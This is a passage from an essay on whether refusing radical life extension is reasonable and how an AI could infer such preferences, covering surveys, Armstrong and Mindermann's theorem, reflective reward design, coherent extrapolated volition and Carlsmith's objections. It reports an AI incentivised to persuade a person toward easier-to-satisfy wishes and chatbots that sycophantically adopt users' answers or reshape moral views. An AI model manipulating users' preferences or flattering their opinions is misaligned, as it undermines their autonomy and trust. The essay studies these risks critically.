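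One way to reconcile the two is to say that a good person lives out the natural human span and then lets death come, and that medicine should restore only the years that disease would take from us. Fileva replies that the natural span is an accident of evolution. If we had evolved to live for thousands of years, as bristlecone pines do, we would not think it greedy to want that long, and if we had evolved to live for a few months, like many mice, 80 years would sound outrageous. She also suspects that Williams's pessimism is an adaptive preference. If very long lives were really unattractive, she says, nobody would mind that only the rich might afford them.

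Fileva does take one argument from nature seriously. Our minds evolved for lives of about the present length, so much longer ones could turn out to be miserable. She thinks this is a reason to proceed with caution.

What counts as choosing death, rather than accepting it, may also change as treatments become ordinary. Before doctors had insulin, dying of type 1 diabetes was a misfortune, but a person who refuses insulin now is choosing to die. If a treatment for ageing became as ordinary as insulin, Ruth's family might stop seeing her refusal as modest acceptance and plead with her to change her mind.

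The freedom to stop also has drawbacks. Fileva expects that some people who had signed up to live several hundred years would want to die and be unable to go through with it, like people who cannot leave a cult or a very bad job. In *Against the Right to Die* (1992), the philosopher David Velleman argued that just having an option can be a burden, because a person who could choose to die may have to justify staying alive. Ruth might prefer never to have to do so. But if the treatment had to be repeated, she could stop taking it and age normally, without ever choosing the day of her death. Elina does much the same when she declines a second dose of the elixir. The freedom to stop is therefore a good answer to Williams and Gorman's worry about being trapped, but not to someone who wants to make way for her children, because she objects to the extra years themselves.

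### What ordinary people think about length

Few psychologists have tested these arguments on the public. The experiment closest to MacLean's claim is by Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001). Participants read about a fictional woman, Jen, who was very happy all her life and then died instantly in a car accident, at 30 in some versions and at 60 in others. Doubling the length of her life made almost no difference to how desirable people thought it was, or even to how much total happiness they thought it contained. When the researchers added five years that were pleasant but less happy than the rest, people rated the whole life lower. They named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24.

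People therefore seem to judge a life by its quality and largely ignore its length, as MacLean recommends. But they did so even when the choice was between 30 and 60 years, where MacLean would say that an early death can deprive someone of a full life. And 60 very happy years must contain more happiness than 30. The participants probably overlooked the length, so the result is only weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

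Williams's argument seems to have even less to do with public refusals. Only 5 per cent of the Australians Partridge's team interviewed mentioned boredom as a personal drawback of living to 150. Most people in Hornsey's first study did limit how long they wanted to live, even with a hypothetical pill of eternal youth, but the researchers did not ask them why.

### Who can reasonably refuse

None of these arguments shows that 120 healthy years would be worse than 80 for people in general. Williams's and Scheffler's arguments apply only to lives far longer than that, or to lives that cannot end. Kass does argue against modest extensions, but most of the benefits he sees in a limited life would remain if that life were modestly longer. Nagel's argument therefore still holds for someone who wants to live longer. If her extra years would be good ones, she loses something by not having them.

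These arguments are stronger as one person's reasons for declining life extension than as claims about everyone. Trisel (2015), in *Does Death Give Meaning to Life?*, concludes that death is not necessary for a meaningful life, but that knowing our time is limited adds meaning to some people's lives. Those people have a reason to decline that others lack. So does a woman who sees making way for her children as part of loving them, or one who has done what she set out to do and has no categorical desire left to give her a reason to go on living. Ruth could hold any of these views without getting a fact wrong or contradicting herself, but they would not entitle her to refuse the treatment on her neighbour's behalf.

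But her reasons might not last. If she refuses at 58 and still has a categorical desire when she dies at 85, she will have died too early by Williams's standard.

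## What an AI can infer from the answers people give

Ruth may have sound reasons for refusing, or she may have misjudged how healthy she would be, but the health ministry's AI receives the same "no" either way. The noisy-choice model, which assumes that people are noisily rational, can score survey answers in the same way as Ruth's smoothie orders. For a choice between refusing and accepting, its formula becomes

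$$\ln\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{accept})} = \beta\,\left(U_{\text{refuse}} - U_{\text{accept}}\right)$$

Each *U* is the value a person expects from that option, and β is again how reliably she chooses. If the designers set β at 1, they can calculate the difference in value directly from a poll. The difference is positive when refusing has the higher expected value and negative when accepting does.

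### From a poll to a score

In Pew's survey, 56 per cent would refuse the treatments and 38 per cent would take them, so the score for refusing is ln(56/38) = 0.39. In the second survey by Donner and colleagues, 25.6 per cent did not want to reach 120 even with good health guaranteed and 74.4 per cent did, so the score is −1.07. An AI that learned from Pew's question would conclude that the public mildly dislikes the prospect of living to 120, while one that learned from the guaranteed-health question would conclude that the public likes it a good deal.

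The clause about health explains only part of this reversal, as the other scores show.

| Question | Refused / accepted (%) | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: treatments to slow ageing | 56 / 38 | 0.39 |
| Donner's second survey: no guarantee of health | 42.6 / 57.4 | −0.30 |
| Donner's second survey: health guaranteed | 25.6 / 74.4 | −1.07 |
| Donner's first survey: only mind or only body stays young | 65.3 / 34.7 | 0.63 |
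| Donner's first survey: both stay young | 20.3 / 79.7 | −1.37 |

In the second survey, a majority wanted to reach 120 even without the guarantee of health. The guarantee moved the score by 0.77 but did not change its sign. The remaining difference from Pew, 0.69, must have other causes. Pew asked about taking medical treatments, while Donner's team asked how long people wished to live, and the two samples came from different places. In the first survey the sign does change, but only because the comparison is with a life in which the mind or body fails.

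The same shift of 0.77 would take Pew's score to −0.38, but nobody has asked Pew's question with a promise of health added.

A larger poll would not settle this. If Pew had interviewed a hundred times as many people, the margin of error would have fallen from 2.9 points to about 0.3, but each of them would still have had to guess how healthy they would be at 110. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about AI systems that learn from observed human behaviour. Some people don't respond, some tend to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests, and some pick the first or last option on a list. These errors are as large in a big data set as in a small one, and the AI learns them too.

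The score also doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong disagreement, which a ministry would want to tell apart. Pew's 0.39 could come from a public in which everyone wavers and leans slightly towards refusing, or equally from one in which 56 per cent are certain they would refuse and 38 per cent are certain they would accept. The decision hardly matters to anyone in the first case but matters a great deal in the second, where the obvious policy is to let each person choose. The scale is uncertain too, because if people answered carelessly, so that β was 0.1 instead of 1, the same percentages would imply a difference in value ten times as large.

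*U* depends above all on what people believe. Suppose that, compared with dying at 85, Ruth would value forty extra healthy years at +2 and forty frail years at −3. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the treatment is worth −0.5 to her, and under the model she has a 38 per cent chance of accepting it. If she were sure she would stay healthy, it would be worth +2 and the chance would be 88 per cent. Her values are the same in both cases, and an AI that modelled her beliefs could work that out. But if she refused, it could not tell from that answer alone whether she dreads a long life or thinks she might be frail.

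### What a second refusal reveals

The ministry's AI can ask Ruth again with good health guaranteed. Suppose it starts by giving a probability of one third to each of three explanations for her refusal: a mistake about health, a final value, and rationalisation. If she refused because of the mistake, she will probably change her answer, so the AI puts her chance of refusing again at 0.2. If she refused for either of the other two reasons, the guarantee doesn't affect her reason, and the AI puts the chance at 0.9.

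She refuses again. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each explanation:

$$P(\text{mistake}\mid\text{refuses again}) = \frac{0.2\times\tfrac13}{0.2\times\tfrac13+0.9\times\tfrac13+0.9\times\tfrac13} = 0.10$$

| Explanation | Before the question | After she refuses | After she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake about health | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Final value | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Rationalisation | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

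The question was worth asking because, whatever Ruth replies, the AI learns a lot about whether she had made a mistake. But it learns nothing about whether she is expressing a final value or a rationalisation, because both predict the same reply. If the AI thought rationalisation was twice as likely before asking, it would still think so afterwards. The example leaves out concern for others for simplicity, but her reply wouldn't rule that out either, since Ruth can worry about a crowded planet however healthy she expects to be.

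The starting figures are invented, but some of them can be corrected using surveys. If the AI gives each explanation a probability of one third, it should expect 33 per cent of refusers to change their answer when the question guarantees health. In Donner's second survey, refusals fell by 40 per cent. To match that, the AI would have to start with a probability of 0.43 for the mistake, which would fall to 0.14 after a second refusal. In the first survey, 70 per cent of those who had chosen 85 switched. To match that, the AI would have to start at 0.86, and the mistake would still be the most likely explanation after a second refusal, with a probability of 0.57. But those people had first refused a life with a failing mind or body, which was not a mistake, so the second survey is the better guide.

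To tell a value from a rationalisation, the AI would need a question that people with a settled value and people who are rationalising would answer differently. It could ask Ruth to suppose that her stated objection no longer applied, and see whether she raises a new one. Suppose 70 per cent of people who are rationalising would raise one, but only 30 per cent of people with a settled value. A new objection would then favour rationalisation by seven to three. But these estimates depend on what the person making them already believes. Aubrey de Grey, who thinks the public is in a trance, might say 95 and 5. Someone who thinks that sincere people usually have several reasons might say 50 and 50, in which case Ruth's new objection would not be evidence either way.

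### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the AI cannot learn those figures from behaviour alone, however much it observes. They imagine an AI that already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, which in Ruth's case would include her reply to every question anyone could ask. The AI has to divide her behaviour into a reward function *R*, which records what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is her complete pattern of behaviour.

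The theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π from *R*. The proof is that a planner can ignore *R* and always produce π. So Ruth's refusals are compatible with a desire to live to 85, to live to 1,000, or to collect stamps, provided the AI can assume she is bad enough at getting what she wants.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest of all:

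- Ruth wants nothing, and her behaviour is just what she happens to do.
- Ruth is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does at every moment, including her mistakes.
- Ruth is perfectly irrational and hates everything she does.

They also show that reversing both the goal and the reasoning in a sensible explanation makes it only slightly more complex. "She wants to die at about 85 and reasons well" becomes "she wants to avoid dying at about 85 and reasons backwards". The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

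These results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue well that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones, but this is still a conjecture. A sensible account of a person has to state how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. To correct for anchoring in surveys on lifespan, an AI would need to know how strongly it affects answers about ages, and no general rule of simplicity would supply that.

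People can understand each other despite the theorem. Ruth's daughter can often tell when her mother has said "I'm fine" out of politeness, and friends frequently agree about each other's wishes and weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. An AI would have to get these from its designers, or from people's judgements of each other if the designers first decided to trust those judgements.

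Looking inside the person's head might help. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls rather than folds. She may want his money and think she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has the better cards. The two aims are opposites in this hand, but someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she was estimating the cards or studying Bob. They would first have to know what each part of the procedure stood for, and nobody can yet read a human brain in that way. Asking Alice is no substitute, because her reply is more behaviour, and the AI would have to assume that she knows her own motives and reports them honestly.

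### The assumptions designers add

Every working system for learning people's preferences relies on some extra assumption about how people make mistakes. Which assumption it uses matters little when an AI is learning how someone likes her coffee, but it could change what the AI concludes about Ruth.

| Assumption | What the AI would make of Ruth's refusal |
|---|---|
| People choose what they value, apart from random slips | It is her wish, including any mistake she makes every time |
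| People have certain known biases | It is her wish after a correction for those biases |
| People are nearly rational, and data can reveal the exceptions | It is her wish unless her other choices point to an error |
| People make good use of limited time and attention | A quick reply counts for little, and one after long thought counts for more |
| People are the best judges of their own mistakes | Her wish is whatever she stands by when she looks back |

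Researchers have had some success with known biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, whose programs infer a person's preferences together with her biases, such as how steeply she discounts the future. If Ruth cares little about the years from 85 to 120 because they are so far off, such a program would predict that she will want them when they come closer. But the designers have to decide in advance that discounting is a bias. They would also have to decide whether to count status quo bias, and that would determine whether the program treated Ruth's attachment to a life of the usual length as a bias or a preference. Bostrom and Ord's argument about mugs and chocolate shows how hard that decision is.

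Ruth's judgement of her own mistakes may change, even if letting her decide sounds the most respectful. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another experiment, researchers argued with people about which of two choices was rational, and some changed their minds. An AI that waited for Ruth's considered view might therefore get a different one depending on who had spoken to her last.

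Rodemann and colleagues would prefer designers to rely less on observed behaviour and more on openly stated principles. They argue that people are fairly good at setting rules for rational choice but rather bad at following them. A rule that an AI must not rely on answers based on factual errors would be easy to defend, and it would help with answers driven by fear of frailty. Agreeing on a rule about whether 85 years make a full life would be much harder, because philosophers still disagree after decades of study.

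Savulescu would use both public opinion and ethical theory, keeping the opinions that ethical theories support. He gives the example of a coastguard who can rescue either one sailor or five. A strict egalitarian would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. Of 109 members of the public, 107 would save the five. Utilitarians would agree with them, and so would contractualists, who ask what rule people would choose if they did not know which sailor they were going to be. Because the public and two major theories agree, he thinks a policy of saving the five is highly plausible. An AI will find no such agreement on radical life extension. Savulescu also admits that it isn't clear whether to follow the theory or the intuition when they conflict.

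### Helping people to reflect

An AI could help Ruth think more about her answer and then ask her again, instead of guessing how it would change. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system to do this for simpler questions. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they think people often construct their preferences when asked, so they wanted the system to help people do this.

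In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada watched a blue character pick apples on a small grid where other characters had orchards of their own. The participants had to teach the system what respectful behavior meant for the blue character. The system selected a varied set of examples, and each person judged them and explained why. A language model, GPT-3.5, then listed the features the person seemed to be relying on and suggested others to consider. The person replied, and could start again if the exchange had changed their mind. Finally, the person answered a question about the example for which the system's prediction was least certain. The language model used the whole conversation to predict how that person would judge new cases.

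Participants spent about 16 minutes in conversation and then labelled 50 new scenes. The system predicted their labels with a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent, where guessing would score 50. A version that collected judgements and explanations but left out the reflective conversation scored 59 per cent. In a second study, nine people decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and the two versions scored 65 and 53 per cent.

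Nine people is a small sample, and the true benefit in the second study could be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. Ordinary machine learning also did better there. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels, with no conversation, reached 79 per cent. The conversational system compared better on respect, where the same kind of network reached only 59 per cent. People disagreed widely about what respect meant, using 12 different features to judge it, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. A network trained on everyone's pooled labels did no better than chance. Life extension is probably more like respect than road safety, because two people who both say "no" can mean quite different things.

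A similar system could ask Ruth to react to several imaginary lives, such as one of 90 years with a short illness at the end and one of 120 years in which she outlives her friends. If she rejected only the lives in which she ends up alone, it could ask whether company matters more to her than length. A ministry would learn more from her answers than it did from Pew's question. But Blair's team could check their system against the participants' own labels, and Ruth has no comparable way to label a life at 115.

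The check is also weaker than it looks, because participants labelled the test scenes after the conversation. If the language model suggested that picking up litter was respectful and a participant adopted the idea, the model would predict her labels better because it had changed them. In interviews, several participants said they had revised their idea of respect in response to the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues report that the system also did better when people held fixed opinions, so influence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They could measure that influence by having people label some scenes before the conversation as well as after.

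### When the AI changes the answer

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking someone what she prefers unavoidably influences the preference she forms, because the wording, order and examples all affect it. In a well-known experiment they cite, people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. An AI that talks to the same person for years has far more opportunity to shape her wishes than a pollster who calls once.

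Language models built to shift people's moral views can do so. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with one of two chatbots before judging it again. One chatbot argued for following fixed moral rules, and the other for choosing the best overall consequences. The two groups held similar views at the start. After the conversations, they differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on respect for rules and almost 1 on concern for consequences, with each group leaning towards its chatbot's theory. Two weeks later, when everyone answered alone again, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73 standard deviations.

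No group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot, but practice would have affected both groups alike, so it can't explain why their judgments diverged. However, people saw the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have partly remembered their earlier answers. In a second experiment, the effect extended to opinions on public policy. The chatbots were designed to take a side, and one that tried to be neutral would presumably have less effect. Still, most of the participants must have thought, as Ruth would, that they were reflecting on hard questions.

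An AI could learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that tries to satisfy a person's wishes but can also change how she behaves. Suppose it would earn 8 points for granting Ruth's present wish. It could instead persuade her to want something easier, and it estimates a 10 per cent chance that her new wish would be what she really wants. If granting the new wish would earn 100 points in that case and nothing otherwise, persuasion has an expected value of 10 points, so the AI persuades her. No treatment for ageing exists yet, so contentment with 85 years is much easier to satisfy than a desire for 120. Such an AI would therefore have a reason to encourage Ruth's refusal. Once a company had a treatment to sell, its AI would have a reason to encourage her to accept it.

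### How language models answer the question themselves

An AI that helps Ruth reflect may also bring its own opinions. Hirose and Uchida (*Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models*, 2025) put 436 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, ten times each in four languages. One was whether they would want to be immortal while everyone around them lived a natural lifespan. Both models answered no almost every time in every language.

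The researchers then repeated the question and added that the user's opinion was yes. GPT-4o mini switched to yes every time in French and nearly every time in Japanese, but never in English. Gemini mostly kept its answer. If Ruth had been talking to GPT-4o mini in French, it might well have agreed with whatever she said first and left her more confident of a view she had just formed.

This is a poor test of attitudes to radical life extension. The question is about immortality rather than living to 120, it doesn't promise good health, and it describes someone who will lose everyone she knows, which would put many people off. Both models are several generations out of date, and newer ones may answer differently.

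A newer model's answer would not be independent evidence about a good length of life either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to questions about the dangers of AI and warns that these answers probably reflect the training data, including published polls of experts, and the choices developers made in training. A model that turned down a longer life might likewise be repeating the views of Pew's respondents and Leon Kass. If an AI then used its own view to interpret Ruth's, it would be counting the same opinions twice. This double counting could be widespread, because models often give similar answers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they agree on around half of the positions in a questionnaire whose topics include the purpose and worth of life.

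### Limits on an AI's influence

Since an AI can't avoid influencing people, Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how it may do so. Their position paper includes no experiment and leaves open how strict each limit should be, but the limits can be applied to Ruth.

The one that best fits Ruth's case is that an AI should not make a person's factual errors worse and may help correct them where there is reliable evidence, but this permission does not extend to moral disagreement. So the AI may tell Ruth that a treatment that slowed ageing would be expected to delay frailty as well, but this does not permit it to argue her out of the belief that a good life ends. Kanwal and Tran add that the AI should be cautious where the evidence is thin. It is thin here because nobody has taken a treatment that extends life to 120, so an AI that assured Ruth she would be healthy at 110 would be replacing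 her guess with its own.

Another limit is that the person should approve of how things went when they look back. This may not help to choose between Ruth's options, because she might be glad of the treatment at 110 if she took it, and might die at 85 content with her decision if she declined it. An AI that had talked her into either choice could also pass this test, because it would have influenced how she judged the choice later. For that reason, Kanwal and Tran also want to cap how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would otherwise have developed. But Ruth's family, her church and the news would also have shaped her preferences, and somebody has to decide which of these influences to include in the comparison.

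Kanwal and Tran would also have an AI avoid increasing the conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Carroll and colleagues propose a much stricter rule, under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that an AI would then hardly ever act. Doing nothing isn't neutral for Ruth either, since she will go on ageing while the AI waits.

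Developers could at least test how much the AI shapes people's reflective answers. They could randomly assign people who refuse life extension to discuss it with one of two factually accurate assistants, one inclined towards longer lives and the other towards natural limits. If about the same share of each group still refused a month later, the conversations would probably have brought out views people already held. If the groups had diverged, as Lyu's did, the answers would mostly reflect the ministry's choice of assistant.

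## Idealized preferences and what they would tell an AI to do

An assistant that talks to Ruth about life extension will influence her, whichever side it favors. The ministry might therefore prefer to know her idealized preference, the one she would reach if nobody influenced her. Philosophers were trying to define such preferences decades before anyone proposed that an AI should act on them.

### What a fully informed person would want

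In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the relevant facts at the times when they bear on what she wants, and a desire that survives this is rational. Ruth might picture herself at 105, walking the dog and beating her great-grandson at cards. Her reluctance to live that long would pass Brandt's test if it persisted and fail if it faded, whatever anyone else thought of it.

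However, what well-informed people want may be no use to the rest of us. Someone who knew everything about medicine would not want to see a doctor. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton therefore asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. The fully informed Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear fluids instead.

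Railton's test works well for Ruth's smoothie, since a Ruth-Plus who knew about the sugar could recommend tea. To advise Ruth on living to 120, Ruth-Plus would also have to know what it is like to be 115. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody can learn this from a description, so an informed adviser would have to live each of the lives she compares. If Ruth-Plus lived to 85, then started again and lived to 120, her memories of the first life would keep her from experiencing the second as Ruth would. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would have to recover all the memories at the end, and nobody knows whether a person who remembered several lifetimes would judge any of them sensibly.

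Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why Ruth should care what such a person wants. Someone who had absorbed that experience might have a different temperament and loyalties, and Ruth could reasonably see her as a stranger. In 1988, David Velleman had objected to Brandt that the same facts can affect people differently depending on how they picture them. A table of survival rates, a film and a novel could all describe a healthy 110-year-old accurately, yet each might leave Ruth with a different desire. Brandt's test therefore gives a single result only if there is one correct way to picture the facts.

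These objections are weak against small corrections. Ruth can learn that slower ageing should delay frailty and still be much the same person. The objections become more serious the more the imagined adviser differs from her.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should work out the idealized wishes of all humankind. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Fred's volition is harder to work out if he is a hunter-gatherer and the question is how to program a safe AI. He would need years of education before he could answer, and he might not recognise the man he had become.

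CEV has several clauses, which Yudkowsky wrote in deliberately poetic terms.

| Clause | What the AI would try to work out |
|---|---|
| We "knew more" | What people would want if they had the relevant facts |
| We "thought faster" | What they would conclude with more time or intelligence |
| We were "more the people we wished we were" | What they would want without the impulses they regret |
| We "had grown up farther together" | How they would influence each other over a longer shared history |
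| The wishes converge and cohere | Where the predictions are stable and people agree |
| Extrapolated "as we wish" | Which of their desires they would want the AI to count |
| Interpreted "as we wish" | Whether they would want to change or replace the whole procedure |

Yudkowsky also described three ways the result could be unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can say only that someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation; at a medium distance, the result would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument; and at a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.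 Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Agreement under CEV depends on how strongly and clearly people hold a wish, as well as on how many hold it. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He gave no formula, but suppose each side's weight were its size multiplied by the strength of its feeling. To balance the 56 per cent of Pew's respondents who refused the treatments, the 38 per cent who wanted them would then have to feel about one and a half times as strongly.

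The AI should do less to bring something about as spread, muddle and distance increase. Yudkowsky wanted it to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" He imagines that our distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

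Yudkowsky revised this within days, in the same essay. He decided he had confused a procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant world. He moved his rules about agreement and influence, including the caution about "yes", to the second category, as optional additions. A rule that requires broad agreement is hard to remove, because removing it also requires broad agreement. He allowed that the starting procedure might still include the rules if they did not make it too hard to improve.

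In that discussion he suggested that an AI might set a few background rules for the world, similar to laws of nature, and leave people to run their own lives. His example of an existing rule was that people age, weaken and die, which he called "the diametric opposite of what I would prefer". He did not claim that CEV would abolish ageing. He tried to discourage such predictions by making members of his mailing list donate $10 for the right to argue about them for 48 hours.

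### Ruth's refusal, clause by clause

"Knew more" deals with the assumption of frailty. If Ruth refused because she expected forty years in a nursing home, an AI that knew she would be healthy could correct her, and she would probably agree at once. This is a short-distance change, and Donner's second survey suggests that about two-fifths of refusals might be of this kind. More knowledge could also strengthen a refusal, for instance if she learned that the treatment causes depression.

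Nobody knows how people's preferences about life extension would change if they "thought faster". Kass and de Grey have both thought about ageing for decades and disagree completely. Nagel and MacLean disagree about whether the value of good years adds up, though neither seems to have made a factual error. A much better mind might find a mistake that all four missed, or it might find that the question has no single answer.

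Another difficulty is that the designers would have to decide how Ruth ages before they could find out what she thinks about ageing. In Yudkowsky's description of the method, the AI gives someone new knowledge, has her think for a year, and sees what she would believe "after growing up for fifty years". Ruth is 58, so this version of her would be 108. If she aged normally in the model, she would almost certainly be dead before the AI could consult her. If she stayed healthy, the AI would be asking someone who had already lived the longer life and perhaps grown used to it.

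The clause about the people we wish we were could expose rationalisation. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing. It then predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the idea, so it does not count killing Steve as part of his volition. With the same access, an AI could model Ruth with less fear of death and see whether she still refused. This assumes someone has solved the problem of telling a person's wants from her errors.

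Even then, a less frightened Ruth might finally be able to think about a longer life, as de Grey would expect, or she might lose her main reason for wanting one. The result would also depend on whom she wishes to be. Her ideal self might accept if she admires adventurous people, but refuse if she admires people who make way for others.

It is just as uncertain what people would want if they had "grown up farther together". Even with Hornsey's pill of eternal youth, Americans wanted far longer lives than Singaporeans did. If people from both countries grew up together for longer, they might converge on either view, settle in between or still disagree. Yudkowsky expected many disagreements to shrink, partly because some rest on factual mistakes and partly because hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. But people can wish each other well, get their facts right and still disagree about how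 long a good life is. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, he thought the AI should stop safely and not force an answer.

The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes a more basic criticism. A hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief might, with a different education, have become a vegetarian mathematician, and the post argues that neither set of values is what he "really" wants. Knowledge would change what he wants as well as help him get it. One commenter replied that the AI would ask the wiser self what the earlier self should want, much as someone can recommend a film without wishing to see it again. This is Railton's answer too. It explains why a mathematician could still give a hunter good advice about hunting, but it doesn't explain which adviser to trust if one possible Ruth-Plus recommends the treatment and another advises against it.

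### Who holds the protected "no"?

Ruth's refusal looks like the kind of "no" that Yudkowsky's rule protects, because she doesn't want anyone to interfere with how she ages. But Yudkowsky also wanted people's wiser future selves to be able to shout "stop" when those people were about to do something they would regret. If the AI predicts that Ruth will be desperate for more time at 85, her older self is also saying "no", in this case to her own death.

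Which "no" the rule protects depends on what counts as an action by the AI. If ageing is the normal course of events, treating it is an intervention and needs a clear "yes". If the AI could easily stop ageing, leaving it alone is also a choice, and people who would regret dying have objected to it. Kass would probably take the first view. Yudkowsky's description of ageing as a rule he would reject fits the second.

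Yudkowsky also held that ruling out a narrow range of futures should take less agreement than steering humanity into one. This does not help either, because each side can describe the future it opposes as the narrow one. An opponent of life extension could call a world where everyone lives to 120 one narrow future among many. A supporter could reply that everyone dying by about 100 is the narrow future, and that avoiding it makes the others possible.

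A voluntary treatment would let the AI respect both sides, because Ruth could refuse and her neighbour could accept. It would not help if Ruth's wish at 58 conflicted with her wish at 85. Predicted regret might favour the later wish, but predicted contentment is weaker evidence than it looks. One commenter on the forum post imagined humans designing a paradise for dogs and removing their urge to dominate each other. The dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards, but another commenter pointed out that this doesn't mean they would have chosen it. Ruth might likewise be content at 110 with a treatment she would never have chosen, or content to die at 85 because she had stopped thinking about the alternative.

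### Carlsmith's objections

According to this idea, what is valuable for a person is what an idealized version of her would value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once considered a version of it his best guess about the nature of value, but he has since described several problems with it.

The first is circularity. Someone has to decide how to idealize Ruth. If she decides as she is now, she may be undecided or mistaken about how best to reflect. If her idealized self decides, someone must first choose how to produce that self. It is not enough to require that the idealized self approve of the method. Suppose method *I* turns Ruth into the person *I*(Ruth). The requirement is that

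$$I(\text{Ruth}) \text{ would choose } I$$

Many methods could pass, including brainwashing. Ruth would probably approve of a method that left her devoted to long life, because she would believe it had shown her how precious those years were. She would likewise approve of one that left her devoted to natural limits, because she would believe it had shown her the value of those limits.

The second problem is indeterminacy. People's values depend on whom they meet and what they read, and often on the order in which these things happen. Ruth might reach one view if she read Nagel before nursing her father through his last illness, and another if she read Nagel afterwards. Giving her all the information in the end might not remove the difference. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light and says that creating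 happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith cannot tell whether this adviser has seen something wonderful or gone wrong.

Carlsmith calls the third problem passivity. Someone who always tries to do what her ideal self would do treats her values as something to look up. But her ideal self cannot decide by asking what she herself would decide. At some point a person has to commit herself, and doing so partly creates her values. If he is right, even a perfect prediction of Ruth's choice would not make the choice for her.

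He doesn't conclude that anything goes. Idealized selves may agree on a good deal, and a person can treat them as advisers without giving any of them the final say. Nearly every plausible version of Ruth would refuse forty years of dementia, so an AI could rely on that with some confidence. If the same versions disagree about forty healthy years, the AI should tell her so.

### Choosing the idealization that agrees with you

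Designers who already have a view on life extension could choose a method of idealizing preferences that produces that view. In one online discussion of CEV, a supporter assumed that if people said conquering death was not a priority, the AI would find that basic training in rationality would change their answer, and would then proceed to conquer death. Another participant found this frightening and wanted the AI to ask people why they disagreed. A follower of Kass could make the same mistake in reverse by assuming that wiser people would accept their mortality.

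Yudkowsky called this danger gerrymandering. He would let programmers try perhaps three definitions of what humanity wants, provided they looked only for a coherent result and not for one they liked. He also suggested that a "Last Judge" might inspect the outcome and either approve the AI or switch it off. The limit of three is a weak safeguard for life extension, which is nearly a yes-or-no question. If each definition independently had an even chance of favouring it, a programmer who broke the rule and stopped at the first "yes" would have an 87.5 per cent chance of getting one (1 − (½)³).

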